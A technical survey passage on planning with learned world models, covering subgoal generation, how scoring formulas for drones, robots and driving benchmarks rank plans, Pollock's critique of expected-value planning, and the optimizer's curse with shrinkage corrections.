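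Accurate prediction matters more once the rollout is long enough to reach the target. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the rollout from five steps to twenty and tested fewer candidates to keep the computation equal. The success rate rose from 17% to 29% with the learned model and from 4% to 46% with the simulator. Prediction errors may explain part of this difference, but the two planners also used different distance measures.

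### Completing whole tasks

Ranking an expert's actions is easier than finishing a task, because the robot has to find good actions itself and live with its earlier mistakes. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore let the planner control the robot in sixteen tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Rollout length | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None after the first | Image of the completed task | 23% |
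| 30 | None after the first | Image of the completed task | 36% |
| 5 | Every step | Image of the completed task | 30% |
| 30, with fewer candidates | Every step | Image of the completed task | 47% |
| 30 | Every step | Image of the completed task | 52% |
| 5 | Every step | Expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

In pure imagination, the robot sees only the first image and then plans from its own predictions. Adding feedback improved results by 7 percentage points with five-step rollouts and by 16 with thirty-step rollouts. Feedback corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but it can't make a distant target easier to compare with a short rollout. The planner that reached 47% used the same amount of computation as the five-step planner because it tested 17 candidates instead of 100.

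Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert who had already solved the same episode, with every object in the same place. The image of the completed task also came from that solution. When Alrasheed and colleagues took the image from another episode, where the objects could be in different positions, the thirty-step planner's success rate dropped from 52% to 32%.

### Choosing among a VLA's proposals

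In the same study, a fine-tuned VLA called $\pi_0$ proposed eight action sequences at each step, and the world model picked the one whose five-step rollout came closest to an expert subgoal. Success across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% for the VLA alone to 77%, and it did not fall on any task.

Of the 39 additional successes, 35 came from four tasks in which the VLA alone had succeeded in 4 to 10 of its 20 attempts. Nine other tasks had almost no room for improvement, because the VLA had already succeeded at least 19 times in each. In the remaining three, it had nearly always failed, and selection added only two successes.

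The comparison favored selection because the VLA alone had no access to the subgoals. But the subgoals can't explain the gain by themselves, since selecting with the same subgoals but an untrained predictor did worse than the VLA alone. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, selecting with the learned model gave 82% of the gain that Alrasheed and colleagues got by scoring the proposals with the simulator.

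On variants of familiar tasks, selection raised success from 25% to 49%. A planner that searched for actions without the VLA, using the same kind of subgoals, reached 99%, so the VLA's proposals probably limited the gains from selection. With new objects or motions, the VLA succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, the VLA with selection in 6.2%, and the independent planner in 10%.

### Subgoals without an expert

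A robot on a new task has no expert solution to copy, so it has to find its own subgoals, which it can take from past experience. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) links frames from the training recordings into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal and uses a frame a few moves ahead on that path as its next subgoal.

Another source is a video generator. The system in *PILOT* (2026) generates a video of the task being completed and uses frames from it as subgoals. On ten long robot-arm tasks from LIBERO, a world-model planner without subgoals never succeeded, and a learned policy alone succeeded in 38% of attempts. With generated subgoals and action proposals from that policy, the planner succeeded in 60%. Replacing the generated subgoals with frames from an expert's recording raised this to 88%, so the generated ones were well short of ideal.

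*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ID-WM, a system that searches for a chain of subgoals using two world models. The high-level model is a diffusion model that takes the current state and a vector of random noise and generates a state the robot could reach within 25 steps. Different noise gives a different reachable state, so the planner can treat the noise as a kind of large action. The planner searches for a sequence of five noise vectors that leads to the goal, and the low-level model then finds the motor commands for each stage.

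The five large steps together cover up to 125 small ones, so the rollout can reach a distant goal without a long chain of predictions. Unusual noise can produce impossible jumps, and a search would readily choose plans that rely on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise noise values beyond a set size.

On PushT, with random starting positions and goals, ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time and a planner with a single world model 21%. Both read the positions of the robot and the block directly. Planning from camera images was much harder:

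| Goal on PushT, from images | Single world model | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps away | 84% | 90% |
| 50 steps away | 16% | 60% |
| 75 steps away | 0% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 26% |

Searching through a diffusion model also makes ID-WM slower than a policy that outputs actions directly.

Zhao, Payani and Ding (2026), in *GEMS*, combine generated subgoals with real frames from memory. Their system extends SAGE and plans 15 steps at a time. If $\Delta$ steps remain, it first marks a point on the straight line between the current latent and the goal latent:

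$$a = z_t + w\,(z_g - z_t), \qquad w = \min(15/\Delta,\ 1)$$

With 60 steps left, the point lies a quarter of the way to the goal. A network then adds a correction, because the robot's real path is rarely straight in the latent space. Next, the system looks up the most similar frame in its training recordings. If that frame is close enough, it replaces the generated subgoal as the target for scoring plans.

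On Cube, 15.5% of the generated subgoals skipped the grasp, showing the block already lifted when it should still have been on the table. Replacing generated subgoals with real frames cut this to 3.2%. The memory is less useful when the recordings don't cover the situation. Two blocks can be arranged in far more ways than one, and in some examples the nearest stored frame had one block about 30 cm out of place. In such cases, the system keeps the generated subgoal.

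Zhao, Payani and Ding compared GEMS with SAGE and with a planner that used the expert's real frames as subgoals:

| Task | No subgoals | SAGE | GEMS | Expert subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 17.8% | 68.8% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Cube with two blocks | 0.0% | 0.8% | 17.7% | 35.6% |
| Meta-World | 0.0% | 31.9% | 54.1% | 79.3% |

On Cube, most of the improvement came from a change in how the generator represents time, which raised success from 67.6% to 87.7% without the memory. On PushT, the system did slightly better without the memory (70.4% compared with 68.4%). GEMS also receives an estimate of how many steps away the goal is, which a robot on a new task may not have. With two blocks, expert subgoals led to success in only about a third of attempts, so the planner would still fail most of the time even with subgoals as good as the expert's.

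## Scoring plans against mission goals

A selector compares plans by their scores, so someone first has to turn the goal into a formula. In most of the robot experiments described so far, the score was the distance between the predicted state and the goal, which gave poor guidance when the goal was far away. Using a different formula can change which plan is selected, even if the predictions stay the same.

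### From a goal to a number

Written as a score to maximise, the squared distance to the goal image's latent $z_g$ becomes

$$J^{(k)} = -\lVert \hat{z}_{t+H}^{(k)} - z_g \rVert^2,$$

so the best possible score is zero. The designer needs only an encoder and a picture of the finished task. But this formula looks only at the end of the rollout, and a plan that swings the robot's arm past someone's face can score as well as a careful one.

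A formula built on rewards covers the whole path. The agent adds up the predicted rewards $\hat{r}$ along the rollout, then adds a value function's estimate for the last predicted state:

$$J^{(k)} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat{r}_{t+h}^{(k)} + \gamma^H\, V(\hat{s}_{t+H}^{(k)})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value function $V$ estimates the rewards after the horizon. Suppose the bridge drone's rollouts cover only the first leg of each route. The drone might photograph two piers on either of two legs, but one leg might leave it with a headwind for the rest of the trip. The rewards within the two rollouts would be equal, so only $V$ could show which route is better.

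Cosmos Policy, a world action model from NVIDIA and Stanford, outputs a value estimate along with its actions and predicted images. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmos Policy*, trained the estimate on recorded attempts at each task. Each attempt earns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1, given only at the end. A moment $n$ steps before the end gets the label $\gamma^n R$, and the network learns to predict this label from the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a moment 10 steps before a success gets 0.90 and a moment 100 steps before it gets 0.37, while every moment of a failed attempt gets 0. A high value therefore means success is likely and near.

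When a goal is easier to describe in words than to write as a reward function, the selector can score plans with a learned judge, usually a vision-language model. The judge compares the current image with the one predicted to result from the plan and answers whether the task is more complete in the second. The plan's score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes".

Designers can also combine hard limits with preferences, as in the drone's original rule, which applies the battery limit first and then counts piers.

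### Scores that ignore what the model knows

A world model can contain the information a selector needs even when the score doesn't use it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) traces such a case in LeWorldModel, a small latent world model. In the simulated test environment, TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. The planner searched over 25-step rollouts and scored them by squared latent distance to the goal. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of those 100 steps away.

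Singh ran the model forward on recorded clips and found that its predictions were accurate, so they are unlikely to explain the failures. Even 75 steps ahead, the prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The latent distance was much less reliable. It rose with the true distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly, so from far away the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

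The latents did contain the agent's position. A linear formula fitted to 350 examples could read it off with an average error of 1.72 units. Singh therefore kept the world model and the search as they were and replaced only the score, first with the distance between decoded positions and then with a small network's estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The network learned from pairs of frames in the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the label. The table gives results for goals 100 steps away, with 50 attempts per score:

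| Score | Extra cost when the wall is in the way | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% |
| Estimated steps to the goal | +24% | 98% |

The middle column compares pairs of points that are the same straight-line distance apart. Two points on either side of the wall can be close together and still require a long walk through the door. The step estimate reflects this detour, although it predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions do. It resembles a value function, because if each step gives a reward of −1, the highest total reward an agent can still get is minus the number of steps left.

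The step estimate did worse on a second version of the model, released by LeWorldModel's developers. With this version, the agent reached 14% of the far goals using latent distance, 70% using decoded positions and 34% using the step estimate. This version predicts less accurately, and the step-estimate network, trained on latents of real frames, has to score predicted latents during planning. Its average error rose from 10.4 frames on real latents to 18.0 on predicted ones. Singh removed most of that gap by adding predicted latents to the training data, but the 34% already includes this fix. The linear formula was less affected by the prediction errors.

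Singh also compared four versions of the model using the original score. Versions whose latent distances ranked true distances more accurately succeeded more often on far goals, and the version with the largest reported one-step prediction error did best, at 80%. An engineer who picks a world model by its prediction error alone could therefore pick a poor one for planning. These results come from a single toy environment in which the agent's position captures almost everything relevant to the task. Planning for robot arms that handle objects is harder, and in the Meta-World tests short rollouts often failed to reach distant targets even when plans were scored by true distance.

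### Weighted sums and hard limits

Many missions have several goals at once, and a common way to combine them is to add them up with weights. For the drone, the score could be the number of piers plus $w$ times the battery percentage at landing:

| Route | Piers | Battery | $w = 0.05$ | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15% | **10.75** | **11.5** | 13 |
| B | 8 | 30% | 9.5 | 11 | 14 |
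| C | 6 | 55% | 8.75 | **11.5** | **17** |

Route A scores best for every $w$ below 0.1, and route C scores best for every $w$ above 0.1. Route B, the choice under the rule with the hard limit, never scores best.

No weight $w$ gives B the highest score. The average of A's and C's scores is $8 + 35w$, and B scores $8 + 30w$. If $w$ is positive, B scores below that average, so at least one of A and C beats it. A scores highest when $w$ is zero or negative.

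On a graph with piers on one axis and battery on the other, a straight line from A to C passes through 35% battery at eight piers. B, with 30%, lies just inside that line. Changing the weight changes only the slope along which the selector searches for the outermost point, and B is not the outermost point at any slope. The selector therefore never chooses B, even though it is a reasonable compromise that covers more piers than C and lands with more charge than A. If B landed with 36%, it would lie outside the line and win, but only for weights between about 0.095 and 0.105.

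The weighted sum misses B because it puts the same price on every percentage point of battery. The operator's preference has a different shape: a landing below 20% is dangerous, and charge above 20% is of little use. A formula can express this by penalising only the shortfall:

$$J = \text{piers} - c \cdot \max(0,\ 20 - \text{battery})$$

Route A is 5 points short, so it scores $10 - 5c$, while B scores 8 and C scores 6. B scores highest whenever $c$ is above 0.4. The hard limit is equivalent to an infinite $c$.

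A hard limit rejects a route with a predicted 19.9% battery and accepts one with 20.1%, although the prediction is probably off by more than that difference. The operator can add a margin by requiring a predicted 25%. If no route meets the limit, every candidate scores minus infinity and the selector cannot identify the least bad one. A penalty on the shortfall still ranks them. A limit inside the score can also test only the predicted battery, which is one reason to add the independent safety checks discussed in a later section.

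### A driving score that uses both

The scoring formula of NAVSIM, the driving benchmark from the section on proposers, multiplies some terms and averages others. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, a driving paper from November 2026, still uses the second version of the benchmark, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced. Its score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

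$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

| Term | What it checks | Role |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | Multiplies |
| DAC | Stays on the drivable area | Multiplies |
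| DDC | Drives in the legal direction | Multiplies |
| TLC | Obeys traffic lights | Multiplies |
| EP | Progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Keeps enough time to avoid a collision | Weight 5 |
| LK | Keeps to its lane | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, given the car's motion so far | Weight 2 |
| EC | Comfort from one plan to the next | Weight 2 |

The first version, which Sun and colleagues also used, has only NC and DAC as multipliers. Its weighted average includes progress (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and a single comfort term (weight 2).

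Suppose one trajectory runs a red light, another waits and makes no progress, and both get full marks on everything else. The first scores 0 and the second $11/16$, or 69 out of 100. If traffic-light compliance were another term in the average, with weight 5, both would score 76 and the selector would not favor waiting.

Rigid rules can penalize sensible driving, so the benchmark gives a term full marks if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. For example, a planner doesn't lose points for leaving its lane to pass a parked van if the human did the same. This filter was corrected after release, so two published EPDMS scores may not be comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists scores from before and after the correction separately.

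The harder form of the test adds a second stage, which places the planner in artificial scenes around the point where its first trajectory was heading and weights each scene by its distance from that point. The weighted average score is then multiplied by the first-stage score, so good driving later can't make up for a crash at the start. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports that the results correlate better with those of full interactive simulation ($R^2$ of 0.8) than the results of the best earlier method without such simulation ($R^2$ of 0.7).

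The formula can also serve as a selector. *DriveFuture* describes the rule-based planner that gave the score its name, which scores a set of proposed trajectories and takes the highest. *Driving on Registers* (2026) writes the score of a candidate trajectory $\tau$ in a general form:

$$\text{Score}(\tau) = \prod_{c \in \text{penalties}} G_c(\tau)^{\kappa_c} \times \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{c \in \text{behaviour}} \kappa_c\, G_c(\tau)$$

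Here $G_c$ is the mark on criterion $c$, $Z$ normalises the weights, and the exponents set how severely each penalty counts. The exponents matter because a car on the road has to predict its marks. A benchmark can establish that a trajectory hits something and set the product to zero, but a network may only predict a 90% chance of no collision, which gives a multiplier of 0.9 with an exponent of 1. If that trajectory scores 0.95 on progress and comfort, its total is 0.86, which beats a certainly safe but slow trajectory at 0.80. An exponent of 5 lowers the multiplier to 0.59 and the total to 0.56, so the safe trajectory wins. Unless the designer sets the exponents high or adds a cut-off, the car can therefore accept a risk of collision in exchange for more progress or comfort.

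### Plans that differ in scope

NAVSIM compares short trajectories of equal length. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that this kind of comparison fails when plans differ in scope. He was considering agents such as planetary rovers, which acquire new goals while they operate.

He argues against the view that an agent should rank plans by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. On this view, a plan is worth adopting only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Two plans compete if merging them gives a plan worth less than at least one of them alone.

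Pollock's example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivering to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering to office 2 is worth 9, so office 1 seems the right choice. But if recharging the battery is worth 5, the plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 14, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 15 and beats that plan, until someone adds another errand to the office 2 plan. Nearly every plan can be extended like this, so no plan is best, and under the rule the robot should adopt none.

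Forbidding plans that bundle unrelated errands would sometimes rule out the best plan. In Pollock's example, a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver but can safely carry only one ton. The best plan is to make two trips, which bundles two separate errands. Plans for the agent's whole remaining life would all have the same scope, but no agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world would have to plan for $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, situations.

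One reply is that the candidates in the basic loop start in the same state and usually have the same horizon, and that the value function at the end accounts for whatever each plan leaves undone. The plan that goes to office 1 without recharging ends with a low battery and the chance to recharge next, and $V$ should include the value of that chance. Pollock accepts that a robot with a fixed, narrow task can choose by expected value, but he points out that the best policy for a larger problem may not contain the best policy for a part of it. For example, if the drone has a second job in the afternoon that needs 35% battery, only route C leaves enough. The reply therefore works only to the extent that the value function covers everything the agent will have to do.

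Pollock's own solution is to evaluate changes to a master plan $M$, which merges all the plans that the agent has adopted and not yet carried out. The marginal expected value of adding plan $P$ is

$$\text{MEV}(P, M) = \text{EV}(M + P) - \text{EV}(M).$$

More generally, the agent makes any change that raises the expected value of its master plan, including dropping old plans. A robot that has adopted "office 2, then recharge" can later switch to office 1 and gain a point. The agent doesn't need to know that a best plan exists. The hard part is then working out how each change interacts with the rest of the master plan. Pollock suggests assuming that the values of separate plans add up until the agent finds a conflict, but he had not yet built a planner that does this.

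### How often scores find the better plan

Even a sensible formula is useful only if it ranks the candidates by what would happen if each were carried out. *Beyond Visual Quality*, by Jianhao Yuan and colleagues, tests this for Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks. A simulator can return to the same moment repeatedly, so Yuan and colleagues could try every candidate and see which worked.

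They took four tasks, ran each three times and stopped at the first four decisions of each run, which gave 48 decisions. At each one, they drew 16 candidates, carried out the first 16 actions of every candidate from the same starting state, and let the standard policy finish the task with the same random seeds. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while an oracle selector reached 79.2%. The difference is the headroom, the most that any selector could add:

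$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t \in M} (1 - q_t)$$

$N$ is the number of decisions, $M$ is the set of decisions at which some candidates succeed and others fail, and $q_t$ is the share of candidates that succeed at decision $t$. Only 6 of the 48 decisions were mixed, and on average 17.7% of the candidates at those six succeeded. At the other 42, the candidates all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference to the result. The headroom is therefore $6/48 \times (1 - 0.177)$, or 10.3 percentage points.

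Yuan and colleagues then let three selectors choose from the same candidates. One used Cosmos Policy's learned value. Another used image similarity between the current view and the predicted one, which is an odd measure of progress because it favours futures in which little changes. The third was a vision-language judge that compared the two images. They also ran a second panel of 64 decisions, described below:

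| Selector | 48 early decisions | 64 decisions from all phases |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Image similarity | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language judge | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

At the six mixed decisions, the learned value and the judge never picked a candidate that worked, and image similarity did so once. Random choice would pick a working candidate about once in six decisions, so these counts don't show that the selectors were worse than chance.

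In the first panel, Cosmos Policy predicted the scene after 32 actions, but the robot carried out only 16 of them before it planned again, which put the selectors at a disadvantage. In the second panel, the robot carried out all 32, and the decisions came from 64 separate runs at early, middle and late stages. Thirteen decisions were mixed. The learned value gained 1.4 points over random choice, about 15% of the headroom, with a 95% range from −2.8 to +5.8. Breaking its ties at random instead of taking the first candidate cut its success rate to 50.3%.

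Yuan and colleagues also let selectors control the robot throughout whole tasks, choosing among four candidates at every decision. They tested 17 scoring rules on 24 tasks. Success ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate without selection, and no rule showed a clear gain. For two of the rules that used numerical ratings from a vision-language model, all four candidates got the same rating at 60% and 79% of decisions, so the ratings often gave no basis for choosing between them.

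It is unclear from the study why the selectors missed the good candidates. The predicted images may not have shown the difference, or the scores may not have reflected it. In a separate set of decisions, predicted images for the same decision differed by only 0.6% in pixel error on average, leaving little difference to detect. Testing the two explanations would require comparing each predicted image with the real one after the same actions, but Yuan and colleagues did not save the real images. The size of the headroom is also uncertain. Four of the six mixed decisions in the first panel came from a single attempt to turn off a stove, and without that attempt the headroom falls from 10.3 to 4.0 points.

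These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that planning raised the average score of their model, Cosmos Policy, by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks. In these tasks, a real two-armed robot collected scattered candies in a bowl and put candy in a zip-up bag. But their selector was much better prepared, because they had fine-tuned a copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts, including failures. They did this because a model trained only on demonstrations sees little of what can go wrong. Before this training, the model could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider.

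The original model proposed the actions, and the fine-tuned copy predicted and scored their results. For each action, the copy made three predictions and estimated the value of each prediction five times. It then checked whether most of the 15 estimates indicated success or failure, and averaged only those in the majority. Kim and colleagues also tried estimating the value directly from the current state and the action, without predicting the future state, but this worked less well. Planning took about five seconds for every two seconds of movement.

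Yuan and colleagues used the released model without this extra training and say they did not test the refined system, so both findings can hold. The released model's value estimate is a weak selector in simulated kitchens, but an estimate trained on the robot's own successes and failures can be a useful one, at least on two hard tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, report gains from a score that contains no measure of the goal. They assume that a world action model which has read the instruction already aims at the goal, so the selector only has to find a candidate whose prediction is likely to come true. Their score combines two quantities, each rescaled across the candidates:

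$$c_n = \lambda\, \tilde{s}_n^{\,\text{video}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde{s}_n^{\,\text{action}}$$

The system chooses the plan with the lowest $c_n$. The video term initially measures how improbable the predicted video is under the model. The action term measures how much the actions changed during denoising, on the assumption that a direct path indicates a stable action. After each move, the system compares the predicted images with the real ones and trains a small network to forecast the mismatch. Once the network has enough examples, its forecast replaces the original video term. Of the runs with the smallest early mismatch, 4.9% failed, compared with 21.2% of those with the largest.

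Zhang, Ito and colleagues tested the method on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, in scenes with random variations. When the model had seen few such scenes in training, selection raised success from 55.8% to 60.9%, while choosing at random from the candidates gave 53.5%. Most of the improvement came from the forecast, which reached 59.3% when used alone, while neither of the other two measures exceeded 55.4%. With a fully trained model, selection raised success only from 91.55% to 92.28%.

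The forecast was trained on what happened after the robot acted, and so was Kim and colleagues' refined value estimate. None of the selectors Yuan and colleagues tested was trained on outcomes from the kitchen tasks. The training may explain much of the difference in results, but the three studies used different tasks and two different models, and nobody has yet compared these selectors on the same candidates.

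## Why the highest-scoring plan can disappoint

When a selector's scores contain errors, the highest-scoring plan is often one whose error happened to raise its score, so it tends to turn out worse than its score suggested. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options such as investments by estimated value. It also applies to an agent that ranks rollouts.

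### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the score of plan $k$ is its true value plus a random error, $J^{(k)} = v^{(k)} + \varepsilon^{(k)}$, and the errors average zero, so that no plan is overrated in advance. Let $j$ be the plan with the highest score and $m$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

$$v^{(j)} - J^{(j)} \;\le\; v^{(j)} - J^{(m)} \;\le\; v^{(m)} - J^{(m)}.$$

The first step holds because $j$ has the highest score, and the second because $m$ has the highest value. The right-hand side averages zero because $m$ does not depend on the errors. The left-hand side, the true value of the chosen plan minus its score, therefore averages zero or less, and exactly zero only if the best plan always gets the top score.

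The effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner looks better than it is by the following amounts:

| Candidates | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

For errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the overestimate grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. This formula is somewhat too high at these sizes, but it correctly shows that the overestimate keeps growing slowly as $K$ increases.

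When the plans are equally good, picking the one with the luckiest score does harm only if the agent relies on that score. Suppose a drone would land with 18% battery on any of sixteen routes, the minimum is 20%, and the predictions have a random error of 3 points. The highest of the sixteen predictions averages $18 + 1.77 \times 3$, or 23.3%, so the drone takes off on a route that breaks the limit. Raising the minimum to 25% would usually reject these routes, but with a hundred routes the highest prediction averages 25.5%, so a fixed safety margin protects less as the proposer generates more candidates.

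The curse weakens when the plans really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22 for a gap of 1, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does. A planner that resamples around its best candidates belongs near the top of the table because its final candidates are all similar.

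### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the plan's value and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. If values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected score is

$$\hat{v}^{(k)} = \mu_0 + w_k\,(J^{(k)} - \mu_0), \qquad w_k = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_k^2}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average value of plans of this kind, $\sigma_0$ is the spread of their true values, and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the error in plan $k$'s score. The formula pulls every score towards $\mu_0$, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. If all plans are equally good, $\sigma_0$ is zero and the highest-scoring plan's apparent advantage disappears.

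When every score is equally noisy, the correction changes what the agent should expect but not the ranking of plans. When the noise differs between plans, it can also change which plan the agent should choose. Suppose a drone lands with 20% battery on average across routes, with a true spread of 4 points. The agent predicts 26% for a familiar route, with an error of 2 points, and 30% for an unfamiliar one, with an error of 6 points. The corrected predictions are 24.8% and 23.1%, so the agent should choose the familiar route.

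*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, proves that the corrected scores are right on average for the chosen plan, and that choosing by them is on average at least as good as choosing by the raw scores. Both results assume that the agent has the right values for $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. An agent that knows little will usually assume too wide a spread, which makes its correction too weak. A rough correction may still be worth having. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

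Another option is to choose a plan with one set of scores and then score the winner again with an independent set. The second score played no part in the choice, so the choice doesn't bias it. Double Q-learning applies this idea to value functions. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate for one action using the highest estimate among the next actions, which builds this upward bias into the value function. Double Q-learning keeps two value functions and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it.

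### Errors that cancel out of the comparison

An error that raises every plan's score equally does not change which plan the agent chooses. This helps explain why a world model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent chooses plans with it.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, show this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, while distractor objects move around without affecting the task. They added noise to a perfect world model. One version had all its noise in the irrelevant features, and another had most of it in the agent, the key and the door. The two versions' total prediction errors were within 1% of each other, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with the first, the same as with the perfect model, and 37% with the second.

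The designers of that grid world know which features matter. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the error in latent predictions into two parts without needing such knowledge. They roll out many plans from one starting state and compare the predictions with the real outcomes. The shared error is the average error over all the plans, and each plan's action-relative error is what remains after subtracting that average. They tested four families of world models on four tasks, with 300 plans from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task.

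Min and colleagues then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of the 14 combinations, correcting the smaller, action-relative part improved both the ranking of plans and the quality of the top 30 more than correcting the larger, shared part did. No combination clearly showed the opposite. But in a separate test with LeWorldModel, the small latent model that Singh studied, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks. Shared error can affect the choice of plan because shifting every predicted outcome in one direction changes the distances just as shifting the goal in the opposite direction would, and a large enough shift changes which plan is closest.

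### When better predictions improve selection

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested whether training that improves a world model's predictions also improves the choice of plan. At each test state, they froze the planner's final set of candidates, drew 128 of them and ran each one in the simulator. They then used every model to choose from this fixed pool of plans with known outcomes. Comparing success rates would not have answered the question, because a planner with a different world model also searches different plans and reaches different states.

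Let $q$ be the task error at the end of a plan, such as the distance from a block to its target. Plan $j$ is the one the selector picks from predictions, $r$ is the one the same scoring formula would pick from the real outcomes, and $m$ is the best in the pool. The regret, or the loss from not choosing $m$, splits into two parts:

$$q_j - q_m = \underbrace{(q_j - q_r)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(q_r - q_m)}_{\text{objective}}$$

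If the three plans leave the block 6 cm, 3 cm and 2 cm from its target, the regret is 4 cm, with 3 cm due to wrong predictions and 1 cm due to the scoring formula. Before further training, wrong predictions were the main source of bad picks for every pair of model and task. They caused bad picks in 28% to 94% of states, while the formula caused them in 0% to 20%. Singh's failures, which came from the formula, involved goals 100 steps away, whereas these tasks were short.

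Lu and colleagues took six released models, covering two families and five tasks, and trained each further with each of three recipes, giving 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but selection improved significantly in only 7 on the development pools, which they used to design their method. The clearest failure was on Cube, where one recipe cut prediction error by 23% and changed 80% of the picks, but made 13% of picks better and 16% worse. That recipe added the planner's own candidates and their real outcomes to the training data. Across tasks, this addition made no detectable difference to selection.

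To explain the gap, Lu and colleagues isolate the part of the error that can reorder plans. Suppose the predicted cost of plan $k$ is $\hat{c}_k$ and the cost computed from its real outcome is $c_k$, with lower costs better. Multiplying all the predicted costs by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ never changes which is lowest. The Decision-Relevant Residual (DRR) is the worst error that remains after the most favourable such rescaling:

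$$\text{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\;b}\;\max_k\;\lvert a\hat{c}_k + b - c_k\rvert$$

A small example shows how far this can depart from ordinary prediction error:

| Plan | Real cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

Model A's costs are off by 3 to 7 units, but they are exactly twice the real costs plus 1, so its DRR is zero and it picks the best plan. Model B's costs are off by at most 1 unit, yet it picks plan 2. The best rescaling of Model B's costs, with $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.625$, still leaves an error of 0.875 on every plan.

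The DRR limits how much a bad pick can cost. Write $u_k$ for the error left after the best rescaling, so that $a\hat{c}_k + b = c_k + u_k$. Plan $j$ has the lowest predicted cost, so $c_j + u_j \le c_r + u_r$. Rearranging gives

$$c_j - c_r \le u_r - u_j \le 2\,\text{DRR}.$$

For model B the bound is 1.75, and the actual loss is 1. The bound also implies that the selector finds the best plan whenever that plan beats the runner-up by more than twice the DRR. However, the bound applies to the latent cost, and a plan with a low latent cost can still do badly at the task.

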